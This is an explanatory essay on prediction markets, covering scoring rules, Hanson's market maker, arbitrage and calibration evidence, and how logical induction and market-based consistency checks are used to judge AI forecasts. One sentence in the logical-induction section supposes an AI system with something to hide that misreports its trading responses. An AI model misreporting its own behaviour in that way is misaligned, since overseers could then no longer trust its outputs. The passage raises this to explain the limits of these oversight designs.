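# Market-based designs for eliciting truth from AI systems

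## How a prediction market turns bets into a probability

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated claim turns out true, and nothing if it turns out false. They trade while the answer is still unknown, and the share price serves as an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Americans bet on elections this way on New York's curb exchanges in the 1880s, and the University of Iowa ran a small academic market on the 1988 presidential election. The two big exchanges today are Kalshi, which holds a US federal licence, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Together they take billions of dollars in bets on elections, sport, inflation figures and the weather.

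Some researchers also want to use this mechanism to get true answers, or at least well-founded beliefs, from AI systems. Their designs keep only some parts of a prediction market, so it helps to know first what each part does.

### From a share to a price

Suppose a share that pays $1 if a claim is true sells for 60 cents. A trader who thinks the claim is 70% likely values the share at 0.70 × $1, or 70 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents on each one she buys. Her purchases use up the cheapest offers, and the price rises until it reaches her estimate or she runs out of money or is unwilling to risk more. A trader who thinks the claim is only 50% likely buys the opposite share, which pays $1 if the claim is false. It sells for 40 cents and he values it at 50, and his purchases push the price of the first share down. The price settles where demand for the two shares balances. This is the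 basis for the usual convention, stated in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), that a price of X cents implies an X% chance that the claim is true.

Trading can start before anyone owns shares. If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, together they have put up $1. Polymarket locks that dollar away, issues one share of each kind, and pays the dollar to whoever turns out to be right (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*). In practice, the two prices can add up to more than $1, because people who post offers want a slightly better price than people who accept them. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a Kalshi market on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, a Yes share cost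 32 cents and a No share 72 cents, for a total of $1.04. Those prices put the probability of Yes between 28% and 32%.

A prediction market's price equals the traders' average belief only under certain assumptions about how people bet. Bürgi and colleagues recount a result by the economist Charles Manski that if traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 50 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Later work showed that the price can be read as the average belief if traders bet more cautiously (formally, if they maximise the logarithm of their wealth) and their beliefs are spread symmetrically around the mean. How closely real prices match the actual frequency of events therefore has to be measured, and economists have measured it a good deal in the last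 two years.

### Paying one forecaster for an honest number

One can also get a probability by asking a single forecaster and paying them by a formula once the outcome is known. The formula must be chosen carefully, because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose it pays a number of dollars equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports x expects to earn 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) dollars. This grows with x, so the best report is 100%.

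A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its real probability. Under the logarithmic score, the most important rule for what follows, a forecaster who reports x scores ln x if the claim turns out true and ln(1 − x) if it turns out false. If the forecaster's real belief is 70%, reporting 70% has an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for reporting 50% and −0.76 for reporting 90%. For any belief π, the expected score is π ln x + (1 − π) ln(1 − x), and setting its slope to zero gives x = π. Penalties are harsh near 0% and 100%, and a report of 0% for a claim that turns out true scores minus infinity. The Brier score is a gentler proper rule that takes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

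### A market maker that is only a formula

Scoring rules work for a single forecaster and ordinary markets work for crowds, but in a market with few traders, someone with information may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated market maker that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to two papers by Hanson (2003, 2007), and the version that sells shares through a cost function to Chen and Pennock (2007).

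The cost function is

C(q) = b log(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)),

where qᵢ is the number of shares sold so far on outcome i, log is the natural logarithm, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A trader who wants to move the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of Yes is exp(q_Yes/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices of all outcomes always add up to exactly $1.

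In a new Yes/No market with b = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50 and C is 100 × ln 2, about 69.31. If a trader buys 50 Yes shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), about 97.41, so she pays $28.09, or roughly 56 cents a share. Her purchase raises the price to about 0.62. She collects $50 if the claim is true, for a profit of $21.91, and loses her $28.09 if it is false.

She stops there if she believes the probability is 62%. At that belief, her 50 shares are worth $31.00 to her, so she expects a profit of $2.91. With 25 shares she would have expected $2.22. With 100 shares she would have paid $62.01 for something she values at $62.00, and driven the price to 0.73. Her expected profit is highest when she trades until the price equals her belief, just as a proper scoring rule gives her the highest expected score when she reports her true belief.

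In fact it is the same rule. From the price formula, b ln(price of Yes) = q_Yes − C(q). So when a trader moves the totals from q to q′, her profit if the claim is true, which is the number of new Yes shares minus their cost, equals

b ln(new price) − b ln(old price).

The operator pays each trader b times the difference between the logarithmic score of her forecast and the score of the forecast she found on arrival. For the trade above, this is 100 × ln(0.6225/0.50) = 21.91 if the claim is true and 100 × ln(0.3775/0.50) = −28.09 if it is false. A trader who repeats the standing price earns nothing, and one who makes the forecast worse loses money.

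A second trader who believes the probability is 40% would trade the price down from 0.62 to 0.40. He would lose $44.22 if the claim is true and gain $46.33 if it is false. When the two traders' payoffs are added together, the intermediate price cancels out. The same happens with any number of traders, so the operator's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices. The most the operator can lose is 100 × ln 2, or about $69.30, which happens when the claim is true and the price closes at 1.00. This maximum loss can be thought of as the fee for the information. A larger b raises the fee and makes the price harder to move. At b = 1,000, the same 50 shares would have moved the price from 0.50 to only about 0.51, and the operator could lose up to $693.

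### Prices that contradict one another

The LMSR formula keeps prices consistent within one market, but traders have to keep them consistent across separate markets. For example, one basketball contract might be on the home team winning and another on it winning by two points or more. The second outcome implies the first, so it can't be more likely. If the first contract trades at 70 cents and the second at 75, a trader can buy Yes on the first for 70 cents and No on the second for 25, spending 95 cents in total. At least one of her shares will pay $1 whatever the score, and both will if the team wins by one point.

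This is arbitrage, a set of trades that makes money however the questions resolve. It is possible only when prices are inconsistent with one another, and the arbitrageur needs no opinion about basketball. Her buying pushes the two prices back towards consistency, so a market with no arbitrage left has prices that obey the laws of probability, though they may still be badly inaccurate.

### What the accuracy rests on

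Economists' explanations of why such prices should be accurate lean on five properties.

1. An outside event settles the bet. Officials count the votes whatever the traders think, and the count decides which shares pay, a step that traders call resolution. Hossain and colleagues stress how much this leaves out, since many questions turn on judgement and no date will ever answer them.
2. Traders risk their own money. This gives them a reason to bet on what they expect and not on what they would like.
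3. Many traders hold different information. Among perfectly rational traders who started from the same beliefs, a classic theorem predicts no trade at all. It also helps if some of them are simply mistaken, because their losses pay the better informed for turning up. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found this subsidy in 41.6 million Kalshi trades: people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No.
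4. Anyone may enter. Whoever knows better can correct the price without an invitation, and in whatever size the knowledge justifies.
5. Moving the price away from the truth is costly. In the LMSR market above, a trader who privately believes 50% and pushes the price to 0.90 expects to lose about $51, and whoever pushes it back can expect to collect that money.

The evidence for the second property is unusually good. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed anonymised records of every trade in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. The traders were not representative of the electorate, as 86% were men and half were under 30. People who traded only once seem to have bet on the candidate they wanted to win. They put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for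 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home districts voted. On PredictIt in 2016, where each trader could put at most $850 into a contract, positions followed party registration more closely. Crane and Strumpf conclude that accuracy comes from money at stake and does not require a representative crowd. The PredictIt comparison is also relevant to the fourth property, because a cap on stakes keeps out the people who would bet enough to correct a price.

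### How well real markets do

Prediction markets forecast the 2024 presidential election better than the leading polling models did. Crane and Strumpf computed daily Brier scores for eight forecasters. The four markets without a tight cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and the three leading polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as a constant forecast of 50%. These national scores are limited evidence because they rest on one outcome. The markets put Donald Trump's chances five to ten points above the models' all autumn, and he won, so any forecaster that leaned his way would have scored well. Kalshi also beat the models in the seven battleground states and in nineteen Senate races, but polling errors in the same year tend to point the same way, so these are fewer independent tests than they seem. The advantage disappeared where little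 money was at stake. In 24 House districts whose contracts drew under $250,000 in total, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241.

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied a much wider sample from the same campaign, more than 2,500 political markets over its last five weeks, and reached a less favorable conclusion. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt, the small capped exchange, therefore ranked first, whereas Crane and Strumpf had ranked it behind the others. The two results are hard to compare directly because Crane and Strumpf measured average error on a few prominent races, while Clinton and Huang measured how often markets beat chance across whatever each exchange listed. PredictIt also listed many narrow state-level questions that the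 others did not. Still, the wider sample suggests that an exchange's most famous contract may be a poor guide to its overall accuracy.

Prediction markets had a mixed record in the 2026 elections. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes an October Wall Street Journal article that reported big surprises for the markets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that the markets correctly predicted the Democratic victory in the November midterms. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no more accurate than ordinary election forecasts for most of the race. They became more accurate than the forecasts only near the end, when the polls and forecasts were out of date.

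Elections are few, so the better test is calibration over many contracts, meaning whether events priced at 70 cents happen 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration depends on the subject. Sports prices were close to right in the last two days before resolution. Political prices were too close to 50 cents on both exchanges, and on Kalshi a political contract at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Short-range weather prices were too extreme.

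Bürgi and colleagues found a related bias across more than 46,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative, and their average error shrank as closing time approached, but long shots cost too much. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents returned a small profit. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found in 23 million Kalshi trades on sports results that calibration was almost perfect in the middle of a contract's life but clearly off near expiry. This is compatible with the shrinking error Bürgi and colleagues report, because late in a game the price can be close to the nearly known result and still miss by a few points in a consistent direction. Moshrefi also found that parlays, single bets on several games at once, cost more than the prices of their parts would justify, and that the excess grew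 with the number of games.

### Arbitrage left on the table

If traders enforced consistency perfectly, contradictions like the basketball one would never last. Saguillo and colleagues estimated that arbitrageurs took about $40 million out of Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, which suggests that prices were often inconsistent. But Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules to the same twelve months and found only $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped each account's trades within windows of about an hour and estimated some missing prices. Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and converted them through Polymarket's own exchange facility within about ten seconds. They also excluded mismatches between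 the Yes and No prices of a single contract, because Polymarket keeps one order book for both and the apparent gaps were mostly errors in the data feed. The stricter figure is a narrower measure, so it does not prove that the rest of the $40 million never existed, but it seems the better guide to how much riskless profit was available.

Cheng, Yang and Zou's findings in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) support the view that the market is fairly tight. Over 173 basketball games, they found seven usable price gaps within a single contract, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. They also found 290 gaps between the contract on winning and the contract on winning by a margin. These lasted a median of 16 seconds, but in most of them a trader could buy only about 15 shares before the gap closed.

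Other contradictions in prices can last much longer, when correcting them is slow or expensive. In the spring of 2026, Gebele and colleagues followed 624 gaps across sets of contracts of which exactly one must pay, and 366 stayed open for more than 50 minutes. Nearly all the gaps lay on the side where Polymarket offers no way to turn the shares back into cash before resolution, so an arbitrageur has to tie up money until the event. This obstacle is worse between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched contracts on the same event across platforms and found their prices typically 2–4% apart even where trading was heaviest. Sometimes the events only look identical. For example, Kalshi settles its New York temperature market by a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Usually,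 though, the gap persists because traders cannot cancel a position on one exchange against a position on the other.

### Why people who study AI took an interest

The operator of a prediction market doesn't have to trust the traders or follow their reasoning. It posts a payment rule, waits for the event, and pays whoever improved the forecast. That is an appealing arrangement for anyone who expects to depend on AI systems whose answers people cannot check one by one. A scoring rule can also serve directly as a training signal. Levy rewarded a small language model for matching the prices of the 512 busiest questions on Polymarket, using a version of the logarithmic score, and it came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model of the time. (A model trained this way learns the market's mistakes too, including the timid political prices that Le measured.)

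Three designs go further and use the structure of a market. Logical induction treats beliefs as prices, and counts them as good if no efficient trader can make unlimited money from them at bounded risk. It is the most abstract of the three and the only one with a full mathematical theory. AI safety via market making trains one model to predict what a human judge will finally believe, while a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction. The third is a family of proposals in which AI agents trade against one another and the market price is the answer.

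## Logical induction: beliefs as prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction deals with claims that a long enough calculation or proof might settle, rather than with real-world events such as elections. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging a reasoner with limited computing power by whether an efficient trader could make unlimited money, at bounded risk, by trading at prices set by the reasoner's beliefs. The paper also gives an algorithm that passes this test and proves that many other good qualities follow from passing it.

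### Doubt about mathematics

Someone can know a computer's program without knowing its output. The output may depend on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, in which case no amount of thought will reveal it. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Nobody has done that calculation, but thought alone is enough to find the answer.

Probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the law until someone has proved the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should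 be in the meantime. Mathematicians clearly do have such probabilities in mind. Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes seemed to make the twin prime conjecture more likely, but they had no theory for working out by how much.

Faster computers would not remove the problem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. A formula that defined those probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. The probabilities are therefore not definable in arithmetic, so no program can compute them. Mercier and colleagues then consider a weaker demand, which ties the probabilities to what is provable instead of what is true. Arithmetic can define some functions that meet it, but no program can compute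 any of them. A program can at most produce a sequence of beliefs that keeps getting closer to coherence, as logical induction does.

### Dutch books

The test comes from an older argument about Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time, at odds she thinks fair, but that together lose her money whatever happens. If she thinks a claim is 60% likely and its negation is also 60% likely, she will pay 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents either way. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) used such cases to defend the laws of probability, arguing that a bookie can profit by arbitrage from anyone whose beliefs break them.

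The argument sets too high a standard for mathematical claims. Suppose the reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and a bookie knows from calculation that it is. The bookie buys at 10 cents and is certain to make 90 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so only a reasoner who knows every consequence of its axioms is safe.

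Ian Hacking and later Eells called for a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, and the logical induction criterion weakens it in two ways. It covers only bookies that an efficient program could imitate. It also counts their winnings as a fault in the reasoner only if those winnings can grow without limit while the possible losses stay bounded, so a single gain of 90 cents no longer matters.

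### The criterion, piece by piece

**The deductive process** is the source of proofs. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The deductive process plays the role of the official count in an election market, except that it can take any length of time to settle a sentence and never settles some.

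**The market** is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if the sentence φ is true. These prices are the reasoner's beliefs, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at these prices.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy, and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy lists sentences and, for each, a formula that uses the prices so far to set how many shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. For example, a trader might buy Pₙ(not-not-φ) − Pₙ(φ) shares of φ and sell as many of not-not-φ. If not-not-φ costs 3 cents more than φ, the trader buys 0.03 shares of φ and sells 0.03 shares of not-not-φ. The order shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

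The formulas use only operations that keep them continuous, so a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. This matters because some sentences refer to their own prices. For example, Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. The sentence is true and underpriced at any price below 50 cents, but false and overpriced at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every possible price. If a continuous trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

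A **world** assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On day n, the remaining worlds are those that make everything in Dₙ true. As more sentences are proved, fewer worlds remain. In each remaining world, we can calculate the total value of a trader's cash and shares.

A trader **exploits** the market if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and, for each day, all worlds not yet ruled out.

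A market satisfies **the logical induction criterion**, and counts as a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 30, the trader has never risked more than $15, and each later purchase is a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

In logical induction, unlike on Polymarket, a trader's gain can count even if the shares never pay out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The deductive process will never settle φ or ψ, so neither kind of share will ever pay out, but the gain still counts because the trader is ahead in all of those worlds.

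### The far-off digits of π

In the sequence of sentences "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", A is the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any number a computer could count to. Each sentence is short, but its proof is an enormously long calculation of the digit. What should the market price of the nth sentence be on day n?

Suppose it keeps quoting 15 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then sell the next. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader takes in 15 cents a share and pays out 10 on average, so after 1,000 settled sentences it is about $50 ahead. The trader will have bad runs, but its losses are bounded because a total that climbs without limit has a lowest point.

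The trader has to wait because selling a share every day would leave it with an ever larger number of unsettled shares. Nobody has yet ruled out the world in which all those digits are 7s, and in that world its losses would grow without bound.

If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could exploit it in the same way by buying. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient rule picks out the 7s better than chance. This seems true of π, but the theorem assumes it. Later, once a particular digit has been calculated, the price of its sentence goes to $0 or $1.

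### How to set such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable market that no efficient trader can beat. Their proof constructs one in four steps.

1. *List all the traders.* No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. So the list pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when its time is up. If it has produced no valid strategy by then, it doesn't trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.

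2. *Cap the losses.* For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, make a copy that scales down its trades so that its losses can't exceed b in any world still in play. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so for some b the cap never binds and the copy trades just as the original does.

3. *Pool the copies.* The copy of trader k with budget b enters a common pool with weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k starts trading only on day k. Summing weight times budget over all copies gives $2, which is the most the pool can lose. If a single copy's winnings grew without limit, the pool's would too, because the pool holds a fixed fraction of that copy's position and the rest can cost it no more than $2. It is therefore enough to defend against the pool.

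4. *Find prices at which the pool can't profit.* Start from any trial prices, see how many shares of each sentence the pool would order, and add that number to the sentence's price, cutting the result off at 0 and 1. This rule turns price lists into price lists, and it is continuous because the traders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some price list stays where it is under the rule. At those prices, the pool either orders nothing in a sentence, or buys it at $1, or sells it at nothing. It can't profit from any of these in any world.

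The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the pool's profit on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The pool's total profit therefore stays below $1, so the pool does not exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader does either.

The market learns as traders that lose money run out of budget. Suppose only the first two traders on the list bet on the digits of π. At price p, the first orders 0.30 − p shares and the second 0.10 − p, so they act as if the chance of a 7 were 30% and 10% respectively. Before any budget binds, the first trader's copies have a total weight of ½ and the second's have ¼. The pool's order is therefore ½(0.30 − p) + ¼(0.10 − p), which is zero at a price of about 23 cents. At that price, the first trader buys exactly what the second sells. If one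 digit in ten is a 7, the first trader loses about 13 cents a share on average. Its copies use up their budgets, smallest first, and the price falls towards 10 cents.

Traders as a group gain almost nothing, but money moves between them, and those that have been right can place larger bets. Hanson's market maker quotes a price without information about who will trade, whereas the market maker in a logical inductor sets prices using what every trader would order at every possible price.

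### What the prices are bound to do

Most of the theorems are proved by contradiction. If the prices lacked some good property, one could describe an efficient trader that would profit from the lack, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

*Convergence* is the simplest. The price of every sentence settles down to a limit. Suppose one didn't, and that it fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 40 and sell it whenever the price is above 60. It would make at least 20 cents on each round trip and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market. (The full proof uses a trader that buys gradually more as the price falls, since an abrupt rule is not allowed.)

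The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems converge to 1, those of refutable sentences converge to 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. The proof of this last point uses a trader who spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below a half, 25 cents on another when it falls below a quarter, and so on. If the price sank to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for $1, and a world in which they all pay out would always remain possible.

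*Learning ahead of the proofs.* If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues value the approach most for this theorem, since an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski was already coherent in the limit. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The sentence "On input n it outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still provable for each n, by running the program. The market comes to price each such sentence near $1 by day n, possibly long before the run on input n would finish. Its prices for the three separate outputs also come to add up to about $1, even while they give no indication of which output is right. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved result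 after checking enough of the earlier ones.

A logical inductor's prices are calibrated, in that about 80% of sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true in the long run, if that fraction settles down at all. Le found that political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50 cents. A simple program could bet against that bias, so a logical inductor could not keep it forever. But the fraction may never settle. Imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where every sentence in a block is true if a remote digit of π assigned to that block is even, and false otherwise. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence, yet at the end of a long block nearly all the sentences so far may have come out the same way. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction of true sentences comes back close to the price infinitely often. The bias does vanish if an efficient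 program can find out each answer before the next prediction is due.

Logical inductors also have a property called *self-trust*. Today's price for a sentence approaches today's expectation of its future price, so the market does not predict that the price will rise or that it will fall. Roughly, the price of a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least 95 cents. Self-referential sentences do not break this property. For sentences that are true exactly when their own price on day n is below 80 cents, the price on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

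The market also assigns probabilities to claims about the consistency of its own axioms, those of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n that these axioms yield no contradiction in a proof of up to f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The probability that no contradiction exists at any length does not approach 1, because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

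### Guarantees without a date

All these results concern the long run. "The price approaches 1" means that for any margin of error, there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1, but the theorems put no limit on how late that day may be. If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 are replaced with zeros, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true if its prices are nonsense for any finite number of days, even a million years' worth.

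The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. On day n it has to run the first n traders on the list, then try one price list after another until one works. It doesn't prioritize the questions that deserve attention. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation a task will need, so it can't predict how a real system will perform.

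### A standard for beliefs

Logical induction defines good beliefs but does not offer a way to make another agent tell the truth. Its traders are entries on a list of all efficient programs. They have no private information, because whatever one of them can compute, another can compute too, and they have no aims outside the market. They also need no incentive to contribute information, because if one program doesn't use a pattern, another program on the list does.

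Logical induction has some features of a prediction market in a purer form than any real exchange does. Entry is open to all, and a trader that keeps betting against the truth runs out of budget. If the axioms are sound, the deductive process is right about every sentence it settles. But the traders differ only in their methods, whereas traders in a real market have also seen different things. Before trading starts, the market maker must also know how each trader would respond to every price. An AI system with something to hide would have reason to misreport those responses, and the theorems offer no protection against that.

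AI theorists have used the idea mainly as a model of how a limited mind might reason about calculations it can't finish, including those of other minds. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, introduces it after discussing programs that cooperate with each other only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed resource limit. Such a program can only treat the statement as proved or not proved, while prices on unproved sentences would give it intermediate degrees of belief.

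### From beliefs to decisions

A natural next step would be an agent that uses a logical inductor's probabilities to pick the option with the highest expected payoff. But such an agent can't correct wrong beliefs about the options it doesn't pick, because nobody ever observes what their payoffs would have been.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from decisions instead. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its rivals are "hypotheses", programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

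- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for turning it down. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total shortfall of rewards against promises in those tests must grow without limit.

An auction produces such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. These allowances shrink towards zero, but each hypothesis's total grows without limit, so none is shut out for good. Unlike a bet in a prediction market, the winning bid determines which option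 is taken, and the resulting reward tests the promise.

Suppose in round t the agent may take either a fixed payment x or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π in dollars. Standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. The auction's agent learns to take the digit when x is below 50 cents and the fixed payment when x is above 50 cents, provided the digits are unpredictable at its level of computing power. In a second example, one option pays ½ for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know which option it was about to choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent settles on the certain ½.

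More generally, they prove that the agent's average reward comes to match any payoff that an efficient rule could have secured, so it cannot keep losing to a Dutch book forever. Two such agents playing a game against each other can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives both more than they could guarantee alone, including cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each agent cares only about the current round. The result shows that cooperation can happen but gives no reason to expect it over the other patterns. The theory also has the same main weakness as logical induction. The agent behaves well only in the limit, and an agent that covers all hypotheses of a given speed must itself be slower than those hypotheses.

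### Arbitrage against language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turn the idea of judging beliefs by how much a trader could extract from them into a test that people can run today. They wanted to grade AI forecasts about distant events without waiting for the events. They ask a model for probabilities on logically related questions, treat its answers as the prices of a logarithmic market maker with b = $1, and calculate the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee.

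For a claim and its negation, with forecasts f and g, that profit is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

If the model gives 50% to the claim and 60% to its negation, the arbitrageur moves the prices down to about 45% and 55% and makes about 1 cent whichever way the question resolves. The profit is small because b is small. Errors of the same size yield more near the extremes. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the arbitrageur makes nearly 6 cents from them. Paleka and colleagues count any guaranteed profit of 1 cent or more as a violation.

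They used ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for "and" and "or". One check on conditional probability requires that the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q given P, equal the chance of both. The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold supplied 242 questions, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All had resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could also compute each forecaster's Brier score. Most forecasters, built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, answered 5,000 sets of related questions.

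The table gives the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score across forecasters. A high correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last two columns show how often one model, OpenAI's o1-mini, broke each rule.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini violations, sites | o1-mini violations, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
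| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

A model that was among the best reasoners of its day thus gave a claim and its negation clearly mismatched probabilities more than half the time. The correlations need more caution, because better models tend to be better at everything. Error rate on MMLU, a general exam with no forecasting in it, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, and the combined arbitrage measure does only slightly better. The conditional checks look more useful because they hold up on both sets of questions, although they are the best of ten and the sample of forecasters was small. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks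 built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

They then tried to use arbitrage to improve a forecaster. Their program took GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions, found the consistent prices that an arbitrageur would move them to, and reported those instead. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program had enforced, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

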